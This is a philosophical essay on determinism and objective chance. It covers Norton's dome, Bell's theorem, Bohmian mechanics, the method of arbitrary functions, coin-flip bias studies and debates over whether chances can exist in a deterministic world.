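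Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* reviews several philosophers' attempts to exclude the dome from Newtonian physics. Alexandre Korolev argues that the theory tacitly assumes the Lipschitz condition, and that a dome that was not perfectly rigid would deform enough to restore determinism. Henrik Zinkernagel reads Newton's first law as requiring a first cause for every force, so the mass would have to stay at rest. Norton replies that Newton's laws contain no such requirement. There is also no first moment of acceleration at which a cause could act, since T is the last moment without acceleration.

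Norton also suspects that people who object to the idealisations really object to the indeterminism, since nobody complains when textbooks use point masses, frictionless surfaces and tables with perfectly sharp edges. He accepts that no such dome could exist, because quantum mechanics does not allow a mass to be exactly at the top and exactly at rest, but his claim is about what Newton's theory implies.

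Malament argues in *Norton's Slippery Slope* that whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic depends on what counts as a Newtonian system, which isn't clear. This seems right. Malament traces all the odd features of Norton's dome to its summit, where the curvature is infinite. A particle that is moving at the summit flies off the surface, however slow it is. On a surface without such a point, a sliding particle's position and velocity determine its motion.

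The infinite curvature at the dome's apex matters only because the mass is a point. *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) replaces the point mass with a rigid sphere of radius ρ. When the sphere's centre has moved a small distance q, it has dropped by about q²/2ρ, so by conservation of energy its speed is about q√(g/ρ). Because this speed is proportional to the distance travelled, the sphere would need an infinite time to move away from q = 0 and so never leaves, whereas a point mass needs only a finite time.

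Chen and Kuo prove this for every radius above zero. Their result does not cover every body, since one with a sharp tip may behave differently, and it does not affect Norton's argument about points. The sphere's balance is still unstable, so the slightest nudge would grow. Nobody could predict when a real ball would roll off because, as with the doubling map, nobody would have measured the nudge.

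Determinism can also fail in Newtonian mechanics without a dome. The theory sets no upper limit on speed, and Jeff Xia proved in 1988 that it allows five particles, acted on only by each other's gravity, to arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. A universe that is empty now might therefore stay empty or contain five particles a moment later. Malament again thinks the verdict depends on a convention, here whether a system must have a fixed number of particles. Relativity forbids such speeds, but as Adlam notes, some of the spacetimes that general relativity permits have no region that could serve as a complete initial state.

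None of these cases makes it likely that a patient's future is undetermined. Werndl finds no evidence that this kind of indeterminism is a real feature of physical systems. When physicists find indeterministic equations, they often discover that their description left something out and that including it restores determinism.

### Quantum mechanics and Bell's theorem

Quantum mechanics is a more serious challenge to determinism, because its probabilities describe real experiments very accurately. It gives the probability that an atom will decay within a year, but doesn't distinguish the atoms that will decay from those that won't. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which Niels Bohr and others developed in the late 1920s, nothing distinguishes them. Einstein thought the theory was incomplete. *Does Chance hide Necessity?* (Vervoort 2013) describes the dispute in 1935 as still philosophical,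 with both sides able to keep their positions.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of theories with hidden factors. In a version that other physicists published in 1969, a source sends pairs of particles to two distant stations. At each station an experimenter chooses one of two settings for the detector and records a result of +1 or −1. Suppose that the hidden state u of a pair fixes what the result would be under each setting. Call these results A and A′ at one station and B and B′ at the other. Then

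AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every u, and its average over any distribution P(u) lies between −2 and 2. The experimenters cannot use both settings on the same particle, but they can estimate the average of each product from different pairs of particles and combine the four averages.

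For suitable photon pairs and angles, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last. The combination is then 2√2, or about 2.83. Experimenters have repeatedly found values above 2, in agreement with quantum mechanics.

Besides the hidden state, the derivation assumes locality: the result at each station does not depend on the setting at the other. This is why the same A appears in AB and AB′. The derivation also assumes that P(u) is the same whichever settings the experimenters choose. Bell's theorem and the experiments together rule out theories that satisfy both assumptions, but a deterministic theory may violate either.

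The theorem still applies if we give up only determinism. Suppose u determined only the probability of each result, and that for a given u this probability depended only on the setting at that station. Each of A, A′, B and B′ would become an average between −1 and 1, and the combination would still lie between −2 and 2.

Vervoort discusses two ways to keep determinism without giving up locality. In superdeterminism, past events fix both the hidden states and the experimenters' choices of settings, so the two can be correlated. This is consistent but hard to believe, because the correlation would have to be exactly right whether the experimenters chose their settings by tossing a coin or by measuring light from distant stars. He illustrates the other, "supercorrelation", with lattices of interacting magnetic spins. These systems can exceed Bell's limit, although their interactions are local,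 because the distribution of the hidden factors depends on the settings. No one has yet shown that anything similar happens in the actual experiments.

Bohmian mechanics gives up locality instead. Every particle has a definite position at all times. The wave function of standard quantum mechanics and the positions of all the particles together determine each particle's speed and direction. The wave function also changes deterministically, so the wave function and the positions at one time fix both at every other time. The motion of a particle at one station can depend immediately on the setting at the other, however far away, which is how the theory reproduces the 2.83.

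Its probabilities come from the starting positions. The theory assumes that the positions of particles with the same wave function ψ are distributed according to |ψ|². If a physicist sends electrons one at a time through two slits, each electron's starting position determines where it lands. Because the starting positions follow |ψ|², the electrons build up the pattern of stripes that standard quantum mechanics predicts. The starting position corresponds to u, and P(u) is |ψ|². Chen cites Jeffrey Barrett's suggestion that a probabilistic assumption of this kind is as important to the theory's success as its equations of motion.

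The physicist cannot make better predictions by measuring the starting positions more carefully. In 1992 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì showed that, if positions follow |ψ|² in this way, nobody inside a Bohmian universe can know more about where a particle is than its wave function allows. Laplace's intelligence could still predict from outside that universe where every electron would land.

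### Choosing between deterministic and random models

Like Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics, other pairs of deterministic and random theories give the same predictions. Suppose someone watches the doubling map but records only whether x is in the left or right half of the interval. If all starting values are equally probable, the record has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses, so no test on the record could reveal whether the map or a coin produced it.

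Werndl's example is a simple model in which the temperature in London stays between 0 and 30 degrees. If the temperature today is m, tomorrow's is 4m(1 − m/30). Substituting m = 30 sin²(πx) turns this rule into the doubling map, in which x doubles each day. Suppose a meteorologist can tell only which of eight bands the temperature is in. The observations then match a Markov model, a random process in which the probabilities for tomorrow depend only on today's value. In this model, each band has two possible successors, each with probability 1/2.

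Better instruments would not always reveal whether a system is deterministic or random. For many deterministic models, including several Newtonian ones, there is a Markov model that fits equally well at any given level of precision short of perfection. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had hoped to distinguish deterministic systems from random ones by the rate at which they generate new information, but many Newtonian systems turned out to generate it as random processes do.

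Werndl thinks observers can still have reasons to choose one model over the other. If they could always make finer observations, they should prefer the deterministic model, because only that model has further detail to find. If they found no states beyond the eight bands, they should prefer the random one. With the instruments they actually have, they can use indirect evidence. Galileo's theory of falling bodies gains support from the motions of the planets, because Newton's mechanics accounts for both. Similarly, a deterministic model derived from Newtonian mechanics gains support from the success of other Newtonian models, while a random model constructed only to match its predictions does not. The temperature model would gain this support only if someone could derive it from a well-confirmed theory such as fluid dynamics.

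This is a good reason to prefer a Newtonian model to a random copy of it, but it helps less when the random alternative is also a general theory. Gisin's *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) proposes a non-deterministic version of classical mechanics. Gisin doubts that physical quantities have infinitely many digits, since these would contain infinite information. If the thousandth binary digit of x does not exist yet, the position of x 999 steps from now is open, not just unknown. He had already conceded in *Collapse. What else?* (2017) that this makes no difference in practice. Since his version keeps the classical equations, any evidence that supports them also supports it. Standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics likewise share their successes with atoms, molecules and light, so physicists have to choose between them on other grounds, such as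 simplicity or how they think a theory should explain its predictions.

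## Where the probabilities of hidden factors come from

Bohmian mechanics gets its probabilities from an assumption about where particles start, and any deterministic account of a probability like 30% needs an assumption of this kind. In the formula P(E | I) = Σ P(u | I) × E(u), the mechanism determines E(u) and the observer's information rules out some of the states u, but neither automatically gives the weights P(u | I) for the remaining states. Someone who knows only that the lamp's wiring may be sound or faulty, and that the second circuit may be live or dead, can say that the lamp may light but cannot calculate the probability of 0.82.

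The weights might come from treating the states equally, or from counting how often each one occurs. For some mechanisms the choice hardly matters, because almost any smooth set of weights leads to the same probability.

### Equal weights

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no more reason to expect one possibility than another should give them equal probabilities. Laplace relied on it in his urn examples. People usually apply it to a continuous quantity by giving equal probabilities to equal ranges. If a length is known only to be between 1 and 3 centimetres, the probability that it is at most 2 centimetres is then 1/2.

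Suppose a factory has made a cube with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres long, and an observer knows nothing else about it. The observer could apply the principle to the side length, the area of a face or the volume.

| Quantity given equal weights | Possible range | Value when the side is 2 cm | Probability that the side is at most 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 to 3 cm | 2 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 1 to 9 cm² | 4 cm² | 3/8 |
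| Volume | 1 to 27 cm³ | 8 cm³ | 7/26, or about 0.27 |

The three probabilities are for the same event, and the observer has the same information each time. They conflict because equal ranges of side length do not correspond to equal ranges of volume. When the side grows from 1 to 2 centimetres, the volume grows by 7 cubic centimetres, but when the side grows from 2 to 3, the volume grows by 19. The observer has no reason to prefer one of these quantities to the others, so the principle gives three answers.

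The physicist Edwin Jaynes answered such problems by appealing to symmetry. An observer who knows nothing about the scale of the cube should assign weights that stay the same under a change of units. This requires a density proportional to 1/s, where s is the side, so every doubling of the side has the same weight. The probability that the side is at most 2 is then ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Starting from the volume gives ln 8 / ln 27, which is the same number.

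This removes the conflict, but it doesn't always work. If the side could be anything from 0 to 3 centimetres, infinitely many halvings would have equal weight, and the weights could not add up to 1. It also provides no evidence about the factory. If a machine there spreads the sides evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres, half the cubes will have sides of at most 2, and an observer who bets at 0.63 will lose money.

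A different appeal to symmetry concerns the object instead of the observer. Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, points out that we give the faces of a die equal probabilities because the die is balanced, a physical fact we can check. But a loaded die lacks this symmetry and still seems to have definite probabilities. It can also be hard to tell which symmetries matter. Howson (2013), in a review of Michael Strevens's book *Tychomancy*, cites Jaynes's surprising observation that moving a flipped coin's centre of gravity along its axis doesn't affect how often it lands heads.

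The symmetry of an object also doesn't determine how someone will throw it. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that flips a coin so precisely that it lands heads-up if it starts heads-up. Even if the coin is perfectly balanced, anyone who has seen the machine work would be foolish to give tails a probability of 1/2.

### Counting how often each state occurs

An inspector could open the boxes in a thousand flats and count how many are in each of the lamp's four hidden states. These frequencies, together with the mechanism, determine how many lamps will light if all the tenants turn on their switches. The inspector can work this out without the principle of indifference, and nothing in the boxes has to be random.

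This gives a probability for the next flat only if the frequencies are more than an accident. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens imagines a country that has 200 presidents in 800 years, 20 of them called James. If it had held more elections, we would have no particular reason to expect a tenth of the winners to be called James. He also imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn where half the balls are red and half are white, and 90% of those drawn happen to be red. In his view, a frequency reflects a real probability only if it would probably have been about the same in further trials, or in the same trials under slightly different conditions.

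The reference class problem arises here too, because someone has to choose which group to count in. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are statistics. This is often good advice, since the narrowest class uses the most information.

Choosing the narrower class doesn't help when two classes partly overlap, because neither is narrower than the other. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 2% of people who exercise daily develop some disease, and nobody has counted the cases among smokers who exercise daily. The two known rates don't determine the missing one. If smokers who exercise daily make up 1% of each class, anywhere from none to all of them could develop the disease.

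Narrow classes also contain few people. If 3 out of 10 closely matched patients fall ill, the data are compatible with a long-run rate from about 7% to 65%. Statisticians therefore leave out some of what they know about a patient to have enough cases to count. To do this well, they need some idea of which facts affect the disease, and they cannot get this from the frequencies alone.

### When the weights hardly matter

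For some mechanisms, people can disagree widely about the probabilities of the hidden factors and still agree about the probability of each outcome. In 1886 the German physiologist Johannes von Kries described this informally, and ten years later Henri Poincaré worked out the mathematics for a wheel with alternating red and black segments. His approach is called the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the probabilities of the starting states can take almost any form.

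Suppose that the speed of the spin determines the colour at which the wheel stops, and that as the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black in bands of equal width d. Let f be the probability density of the speed v. Take a red band that starts at speed a, together with the black band that follows it. Every speed v in the red band has a partner v + d in the black one, so within this pair of bands

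P(red) − P(black) = ∫ [f(v) − f(v + d)] dv,

where v runs from a to a + d.

The total variation of f, written TV(f), is the sum of all its rises and falls, with both counted as positive. The difference between f(v) and f(v + d) cannot be greater than the variation of f within the pair. Since the integral covers a width of d, the difference between red and black in this pair is at most d times that variation. Adding up all the pairs gives

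|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ d × TV(f).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(red) is only half as far from 1/2 as it is from P(black). Therefore

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ (d/2) × TV(f).

A normal density with standard deviation σ rises from 0 to a peak of about 0.4/σ and falls back to 0, so its total variation is about 0.8/σ. If the bands are a tenth of a standard deviation wide, the bound is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and P(red) must lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The bound doesn't depend on the average speed, so an observer who thinks the croupier spins hard and one who thinks he spins gently should both put red close to 1/2.

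The bound holds for every density with the same total variation, and for most of them P(red) is much closer to 1/2 than the bound requires. For a normal density, P(red) stays within about 0.005 of 1/2 even if the bands are a whole standard deviation wide. But if a croupier could hit only red speeds, the density would have to rise and fall so sharply that the bound would be 1 or more, which wouldn't rule out any value of P(red).

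It isn't enough for the density to look fairly flat from one band to the next. In *Microequiprobability*, Schwarz took a plausible density of speeds and repeated one small section of it many times. Neighbouring bands in the new density were about as similar as some of those in the original, but the probability of red rose above 55%. In an ordinary density with one peak, red gains from its position on one slope and loses on the other. Repeating one section gives red the same small advantage every time. The new density also has a higher total variation, because it jumps back at the start of each copy.

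The bands of starting speed for a real wheel are not equally wide. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* models a wheel with 36 pockets that starts at speed V and slows at a constant rate δ, so it turns through V²/2δ degrees before it stops. Because this angle depends on the square of the speed, the bands get narrower as the speed increases. The derivation still works if we replace the speed with the total angle, since each pocket covers 10 degrees. If the total angle has a normal density with a standard deviation of 100 degrees, less than a third of a turn, the bound is again 0.04.

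Poincaré let the number of pockets increase without limit, so he didn't have to say how smooth the density must be. As d shrinks to 0, so does the bound, and P(red) tends to 1/2. Later mathematicians got the same result by letting the speed go to infinity. Strevens and Gallow both object that we can learn little from these limits about actual wheels, which have a fixed number of pockets and turn at modest speeds. Gallow adds that a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise. The bound above avoids this objection because it applies to bands of any width.

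The wheel has a property that Strevens calls microconstancy. A mechanism is microconstant for an outcome if the proportion of starting states that produce the outcome is about the same in every small range of them. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. It is 1/2 for the wheel above, and would be 1/3 if a third of the equal segments were red. The ranges must not be too small, since the proportion within a single band is 0 or 1. If a mechanism is microconstant and the density of starting states is nearly flat across each such range, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio. Chaotic systems are often microconstant, as the doubling map is after many steps.

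### The flipped coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed a coin that turns end over end and lands without bouncing. If the coin leaves the hand with upward speed U, it returns to the same height after a time of 2U/g. If it makes A turns per second, it makes 2AU/g turns in that time. At an upward speed of 2.45 metres per second the flight takes half a second, so a coin that makes 20 turns per second makes ten full turns and lands as it started. At 21 turns per second it makes ten and a half turns and lands the other way up. A 5% change in spin therefore reverses the result in this example, and the combinations of upward speed and spin that give heads and tails form narrow alternating bands.

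People rarely flip a coin exactly end over end. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery modelled the wobble in a paper published in 2007. As the coin flies, the direction in which its upper face points circles around a fixed axis. Let ψ be the angle between the two, and suppose that the coin starts flat. After it has gone through an angle φ around the axis, the upward component of that direction is

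cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ,

and the original side is on top whenever this is positive. In a vigorous flip φ is spread almost evenly around the circle, for the same reason that the wheel stops almost evenly on red and black. For ψ between 45° and 90°, the coin then lands on its original side with probability

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ).

At 90° this is exactly 1/2, as in Keller's model. At 80° it is 0.51, and at 45° or less the coin only wobbles and never turns over. Flipping harder doesn't remove the bias. The three authors measured the wobble in a small number of human flips, using high-speed video and coins with ribbons attached. They predicted that a coin would land on its original side about 51% of the time.

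Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, tested this with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping coins of 44 types, usually in sequences of 100. They chose the starting side of the first flip at random, caught the coin in the hand, recorded the result and began the next flip from the side on which it had landed. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, a rate of 0.5077, with a 95% interval from 0.5060 to 0.5094. The rate of heads was 0.5001, with an interval from 0.4985 to 0.5018.

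The interval for the same-side rate was calculated as if all the flippers had the same rate, but Bartoš and colleagues' 2023 preprint lists individual rates from 0.487 to 0.601. An analysis that allows for these differences puts the overall rate at 0.5098, with a wider interval from 0.5050 to 0.5147. Leaving out the flipper with the highest rate lowers the simple average only to 0.507, so the result does not depend on one person.

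Almost all the flippers were also co-authors and could have known what the study was testing. The videos let others check their records, though not whether their expectations affected how they flipped. The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins, which fits the model if practice reduces the wobble. These results are good evidence for a small bias that differs between people, and somewhat less direct evidence that wobble causes it.

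Someone who doesn't know which side of the coin starts on top should still give heads a probability of 1/2, but someone who does know should give that side about 0.51. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), knowing the starting side would earn a bettor an average of 19 dollars over a thousand one-dollar bets. The 0.51 comes from the physics of the flip and measurements of how people's coins wobble, and could not have been derived from the principle of indifference.

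### Probabilities in, probabilities out

The bound for the wheel assumes a probability density over speeds. It may therefore seem that asking what makes the probability of red 1/2 in a deterministic world only leads to the same question about the probabilities of the speeds. Rosenthal calls this worry "probabilities in—probabilities out".

De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, develops it into a general argument that dynamics cannot make probabilities objective. The method is a mathematical theorem, which holds whatever the density over speeds represents. If the density describes frequencies, the theorem gives a frequency of red, and if it describes someone's credences, the theorem gives a credence. The theorem does not determine which interpretation is right, but it shows that the probability of red is robust, meaning that it hardly changes when the density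 changes. De Canson denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity, because the final state of a chaotic system is no less objective for depending delicately on how the system started.

She also argues that motion plays no special part. In her example, an urn holds six numbered balls, with the odd ones white and the even ones blue. An observer who gives balls 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 0.1 each should give white a probability of 0.3. Here too, weights on detailed states determine the probability of a broader outcome, although the colours don't depend on any physical process.

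De Canson is right that the density needs an interpretation from outside the theorem, but the comparison with the urn is less convincing. An observer can give white any probability from 0 to 1 by changing the weights on the six balls. On the wheel, no smooth density can move the probability of red far from 1/2, because of how speed determines where the wheel stops. She accepts that some dynamics have this effect, so the remaining question is what could justify assuming a smooth density.

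Strevens uses the frequencies of actual spin speeds instead of defining a probability for each speed. He requires only that in nearly all long series of actual spins, a graph of how often each speed occurs is nearly flat over small ranges. If it is, and the wheel is microconstant, he defines the probability of red as the strike ratio. The croupier's average speed can change from day to day without affecting that probability, as long as the graph stays smooth.

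Strevens adds that the smoothness must not be an accident. If someone who is not tossing a coin now had tossed one 500 times, the speeds would probably have formed a smooth graph too, because of how human bodies produce tosses. By "probably" he means that this happens in nearly all of the possible worlds that differ from ours only as much as the extra tosses require. He recognises that "nearly all" requires a way to weigh possible worlds. He argues that ordinary measures of time and distance are enough, and that we can use them without assuming a physical probability. Rosenthal objects that a different measure could make the same frequencies look accidental. Strevens's choice fits how we talk about what would probably have happened, but it brings in another set of weights.

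Rosenthal tries to define probability without a density over starting states. On his account, the probability of red is the proportion of starting states that lead to red, provided this proportion is about the same in every region that is not too small. Such a probability belongs to a type of experiment, because an individual spin has only one starting state, which leads to one colour.

A croupier might nevertheless keep choosing speeds that lead to red. Rosenthal responds that such a stable pattern would need an explanation, and that we should then look further back, perhaps to the state of the croupier's body, and count the starting states there. He concedes that it is unclear how far back we would have to go. For a throw of a die, it would be embarrassing to have to include the gambler's whole body and surroundings.

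His account also has the same problem as the cube. We could measure spins on a distorted scale that stretches the red bands, raising the proportion of red to 0.9. A density that is flat on this scale would be jagged on the ordinary one. Rosenthal therefore needs a reason to treat ordinary speed as the right quantity. The most promising reason, taken from the philosopher Jill North, is that standard quantities give the simplest formulation of the laws of physics. That is a better reason than anyone has for choosing between the side and the volume of the cube, but Rosenthal regards the matter as open.

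Gallow interprets the density as the credence it would be reasonable to have before getting any evidence about the speeds. The chance of red is the credence in red that would then be reasonable, given the correct equation for the wheel. Gallow requires only that people not treat very similar possibilities very differently without evidence. This requirement is weaker than the principle of indifference, so the density need not be spread evenly over the speeds, but it is enough to exclude a density with spikes at the red speeds. Like Rosenthal, Gallow has to assume that some quantities are more natural than others, and argues that any theory of correct physical equations needs this assumption.

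One event can have several chances on this account. In Gallow's example, a slot machine calculates each number from the previous one by a fixed rule and pays out when the number is between 0.222 and 0.223. Its owners picked six possible starting numbers at random and rolled a die to choose among them. Exactly one of the six would make the machine pay out on the 300th pull. A smooth density over all possible starting numbers gives a payout on that pull a probability of about 1/1000, while a smooth density over ways of rolling the die gives 1/6. Gallow accepts both as chances. But anyone who knows the whole story should be 1/6 confident of a payout, because the 1/1000 doesn't take into account the information about the six numbers.

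The philosopher Barry Loewer asks what our ignorance of a gas's initial state could have to do with explaining how the gas behaves. Gallow answers that the dynamics explain how the gas and the wheel behave, while the credences show only that the result was to be expected. But if croupiers' actual speeds were clustered in the red bands, the wheel would usually stop on red, however reasonable it was to expect otherwise. To explain why real wheels stop on red about half the time, we also need Strevens's point that real speeds are spread smoothly. Gallow's account is more useful for explaining why a person who knows nothing about the speeds should bet at even odds.

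Strevens hopes to extend microconstancy to statistical physics and population genetics, but it is less likely to help with many of the hidden factors in medicine. Suppose that a drug harms everyone who carries a certain gene variant and nobody else. If 10% of patients carry it, the risk is 0.1, and if 20% do, the risk is 0.2. Carriers and non-carriers do not alternate in narrow bands, so an error in the weight given to carriers produces an equal error in the estimated risk. It can be corrected only by finding out what share of patients carry the variant.

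## Whether chance can exist in a deterministic world

A physician who knows only that 10% of patients carry the harmful gene variant should have a credence of 0.1 that the drug will harm a particular patient. It is less clear that the patient has a 0.1 chance of harm, since a chance is supposed to be a fact about the world, and her genes and the laws of nature already settle what the drug will do to her. Incompatibilists conclude that every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1, while compatibilists think some chances in such a world lie between 0 and 1.

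### The case against

Karl Popper wrote that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism", and the philosopher David Lewis wrote that reconciling the two "can't be done". Loewer (2001) points out in *Determinism and Chance* that neither gave much of a reason. He suggests they might have reasoned that Laplace's intelligence could deduce every fact from the initial state of the universe and the laws, so a probability other than 0 or 1 seems to describe only ignorance.

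The last step does not follow. The initial state and the laws also entail that 10% of patients carry the variant, and this is still a fact about the patients. Laplace's intelligence would know both this percentage and which patients are carriers. Chances in a deterministic world could likewise be facts that follow from more detailed facts.

A better argument starts from what chances are for. The areas of regions on a tabletop obey the axioms of probability, but nobody would set their beliefs by them. Lewis thought that people should set their beliefs by chances, and he called this the Principal Principle. If C is a reasonable person's credence before getting any evidence, then

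C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

for any admissible evidence E. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in A only by affecting credence about the chance of A. For example, someone who knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is 1/2 should have credence 1/2 in heads, even if the last ten tosses landed tails. The record of earlier tosses is admissible, because it matters only as evidence about the coin's chance. A film of the coin landing would be inadmissible, because it bypasses the chance and reveals the outcome.

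Lewis assumed that the history of the world so far and the laws of nature are always admissible. In 2007 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer used this assumption against deterministic chance. As Glynn (2010) sets it out in *Deterministic Chance*, the argument is roughly this:

1. Someone who knows the chance of A, and whose other evidence is admissible, should have a credence in A equal to that chance.
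2. The complete history so far and the laws are admissible.
3. In a deterministic world, they entail either that A happens or that it doesn't, so anyone who knows them should have credence 1 or 0 in A.
4. The chance of A is therefore 1 or 0.

Schaffer also argued that an event with a chance above 0 must happen in some possible world with the same laws and the same history so far. In a deterministic world, the laws and history allow only one future, so nothing outside that future has a chance above 0. Finally, he argued that chances must follow from the laws and the history, whereas deterministic laws entail only what will happen.

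Premise 2 is open to challenge because the complete present state and the laws entail the outcome itself, and so seem to bypass its chance just as the film does. The philosopher Carl Hoefer therefore counts them as inadmissible, and Glynn agrees. An incompatibilist can answer that they entail that the outcome's chance is 1 or 0, and so do not bypass it. Each answer assumes a position on whether chance can exist in a deterministic world, which the argument was supposed to settle, so the Principal Principle cannot decide the matter alone.

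Deterministic chances, if there are any, are unusual because they can guide only people who don't know every detail of the present state. A gambler who knew the complete state could win every bet against people who followed these chances. If atomic decay is truly random, no knowledge of the present would help the gambler do better than the chances of decay.

### Chances in the best summary of the world

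Loewer's case for deterministic chance comes from statistical mechanics, which explains heat and the behaviour of gases by the motions of particles. Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so some arrangements of particles in a glass of ice and warm water would make the ice grow and the water get warmer, but nobody sees this happen. To explain why, physicists also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one) and that probability is spread uniformly over the exact states compatible with that beginning. Ice in warm water is then overwhelmingly likely to melt.

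Statistical mechanics uses this probability both to explain the melting and to make "ice melts in warm water" a law. If the probability were only a degree of belief, it couldn't explain the melting, just as our ignorance couldn't explain how a gas behaves. It also couldn't make the generalization a law, because the laws don't depend on what people believe. Loewer calls this the paradox of deterministic probabilities, and concludes that Popper and Lewis were wrong.

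The argument that chance can exist in a deterministic world needs to be about explanation, as Emery shows in *Chance and Determinism*, a survey of the debate. A rational credence is enough to predict that ice will melt, but Emery doesn't count it as a chance, because it depends partly on the person's evidence. Since nobody's evidence helps to melt the ice, a probability that explains the melting must be wholly objective. Incompatibilists can reply that the laws and the exact initial state of the particles already explain the melting. Emery answers that scientists routinely use probabilities to explain frequencies, and that we do too when we explain why nobody sees a fair coin land heads a hundred times in a row.

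Loewer uses Lewis's own theory of laws to explain what fact this probability is. The world's history has many true summaries, some simple and others informative, and the laws are the regularities in the summary that best balances simplicity and informativeness. A summary may contain probabilities, and the chances are the probabilities in the best summary. A summary with probabilities fits the world better the more probable it makes the actual history. For example, a full list of a thousand coin tosses, 500 of them heads, is accurate but long. "Independent tosses with probability 1/2" takes one line, and makes the actual sequence about 700 million times more probable than the same line with a probability of 0.6.

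Lewis thought that chances govern what happens next, given the history so far, and deterministic laws leave no room for such chances. Loewer sees no reason for this restriction. Adding a single probability distribution over the initial states of the universe makes the summary only slightly longer but much more informative about ice, gases and much else. If the best summary includes this distribution, the probabilities it assigns are chances. They don't conflict with deterministic laws, because they concern the universe's initial state. The |ψ|² distribution in Bohmian mechanics would provide chances in the same way.

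Schaffer objects that the laws together with the exact initial state would be a stronger summary, since they entail every detail of history. Whether that summary would also be better depends on how much complexity the exact initial state adds, and Lewis's theory provides no way to measure this. Glynn replies that such a summary would still lack general statements about what to expect in situations of a given kind, such as ice in warm water. This is a good reply, but it makes the chances depend on which kinds of situation a summary ought to cover. If that depends on human interests, the chances are not wholly objective.

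Emery raises another problem. The probability distribution belongs in the best summary partly because ice almost never grows in warm water. But a summary doesn't usually explain the facts it summarises, so the distribution probably can't explain why this is so rare. Loewer's theory is therefore weakest on explanation, which was the reason for wanting objective probabilities.

Other theories of chance have different difficulties. If chances are actual frequencies, each possible initial state of the universe has a chance of 0 or 1, because the universe has had only one initial state. Frequencies can still give chances for smaller systems, such as glasses of water. If chances are physical tendencies to produce outcomes, deterministic laws seem to allow only chances of 0 and 1. Emery describes Heather Demarest's response, in which a single chance event produced the universe's initial state and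 all later chances derive from that event.

### Chances at a higher level of description

Glynn starts from ordinary sciences instead of the beginning of the universe. Suppose someone crosses two pea plants that each carry gene variants for both round and wrinkled peas, and for both yellow and green peas. Round and yellow are dominant. By Mendel's laws, the offspring has a 3/4 probability of having round peas and a 1/4 probability of having green ones, so the probability of round green peas is 3/16.

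These laws could hold in a Newtonian world. Glynn argues that they are genuine laws because Mendel confirmed them by experiment, and people can use them to predict and explain the results of crosses and to say what other crosses would have produced. If the probabilities that follow from genuine laws are chances, there can be a chance of 0.1875 in a deterministic world.

However, Newton's laws and the exact state of the plants give the same event a chance of 0 or 1. To avoid a contradiction, Glynn makes chance relative to a level of description, just as it is already relative to a time. The chance is 0.1875 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of particles. Information about the particles is inadmissible for the genetic chance. Glynn accepts that someone who knew both chances should probably follow the particle-level chance.

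The link between chance and possibility must change too. Glynn requires only that the laws at the relevant level allow the event. Emery proposes a similar condition for statistical mechanics: the possible world where the event happens must share our large-scale history but need not share our microscopic one.

Glynn supports the change with a thought experiment in which physics is slightly indeterministic and leaves only an absurdly small chance that the plant will not have round green peas. Mendel's laws give that outcome a chance of 0.8125, which Schaffer's principle allows because the outcome is barely possible. If physics were fully deterministic instead, the principle would reduce the chance from 0.8125 to 0. Glynn finds it bizarre that such a small difference in physics could change the chance so much. But an incompatibilist can say that the chance was never 0.8125, and that it only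 falls from absurdly small to 0.

A critic may also suspect that a chance at the level of genetics is just the credence of someone who knows nothing about the particles. In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) try to answer this with a formal model. A micro-state is a complete description of a system, and a macro-state covers many micro-states, as "liquid water" covers many arrangements of molecules. In one example, the micro-state is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step, s becomes 2s if it is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2s otherwise. The macro-state is A when s is at most 1/2, and B otherwise. The following micro-states all begin in macro-state A.

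| Starting micro-state | After one step | After two steps | Macro-states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | A, A, A |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | A, A, B |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | A, B, B |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.20 | A, B, A |

Each starting number leads to only one sequence of numbers, so the system is deterministic at the micro level. At the macro level it is indeterministic, because macro-state A can lead to either A or B. However long the record of macro-states, the starting numbers compatible with it form two intervals of equal length, one leading next to A and the other to B. List and Pivato therefore give A and B each a chance of 1/2 of coming next, which makes the macro-states behave like tosses of a fair coin.

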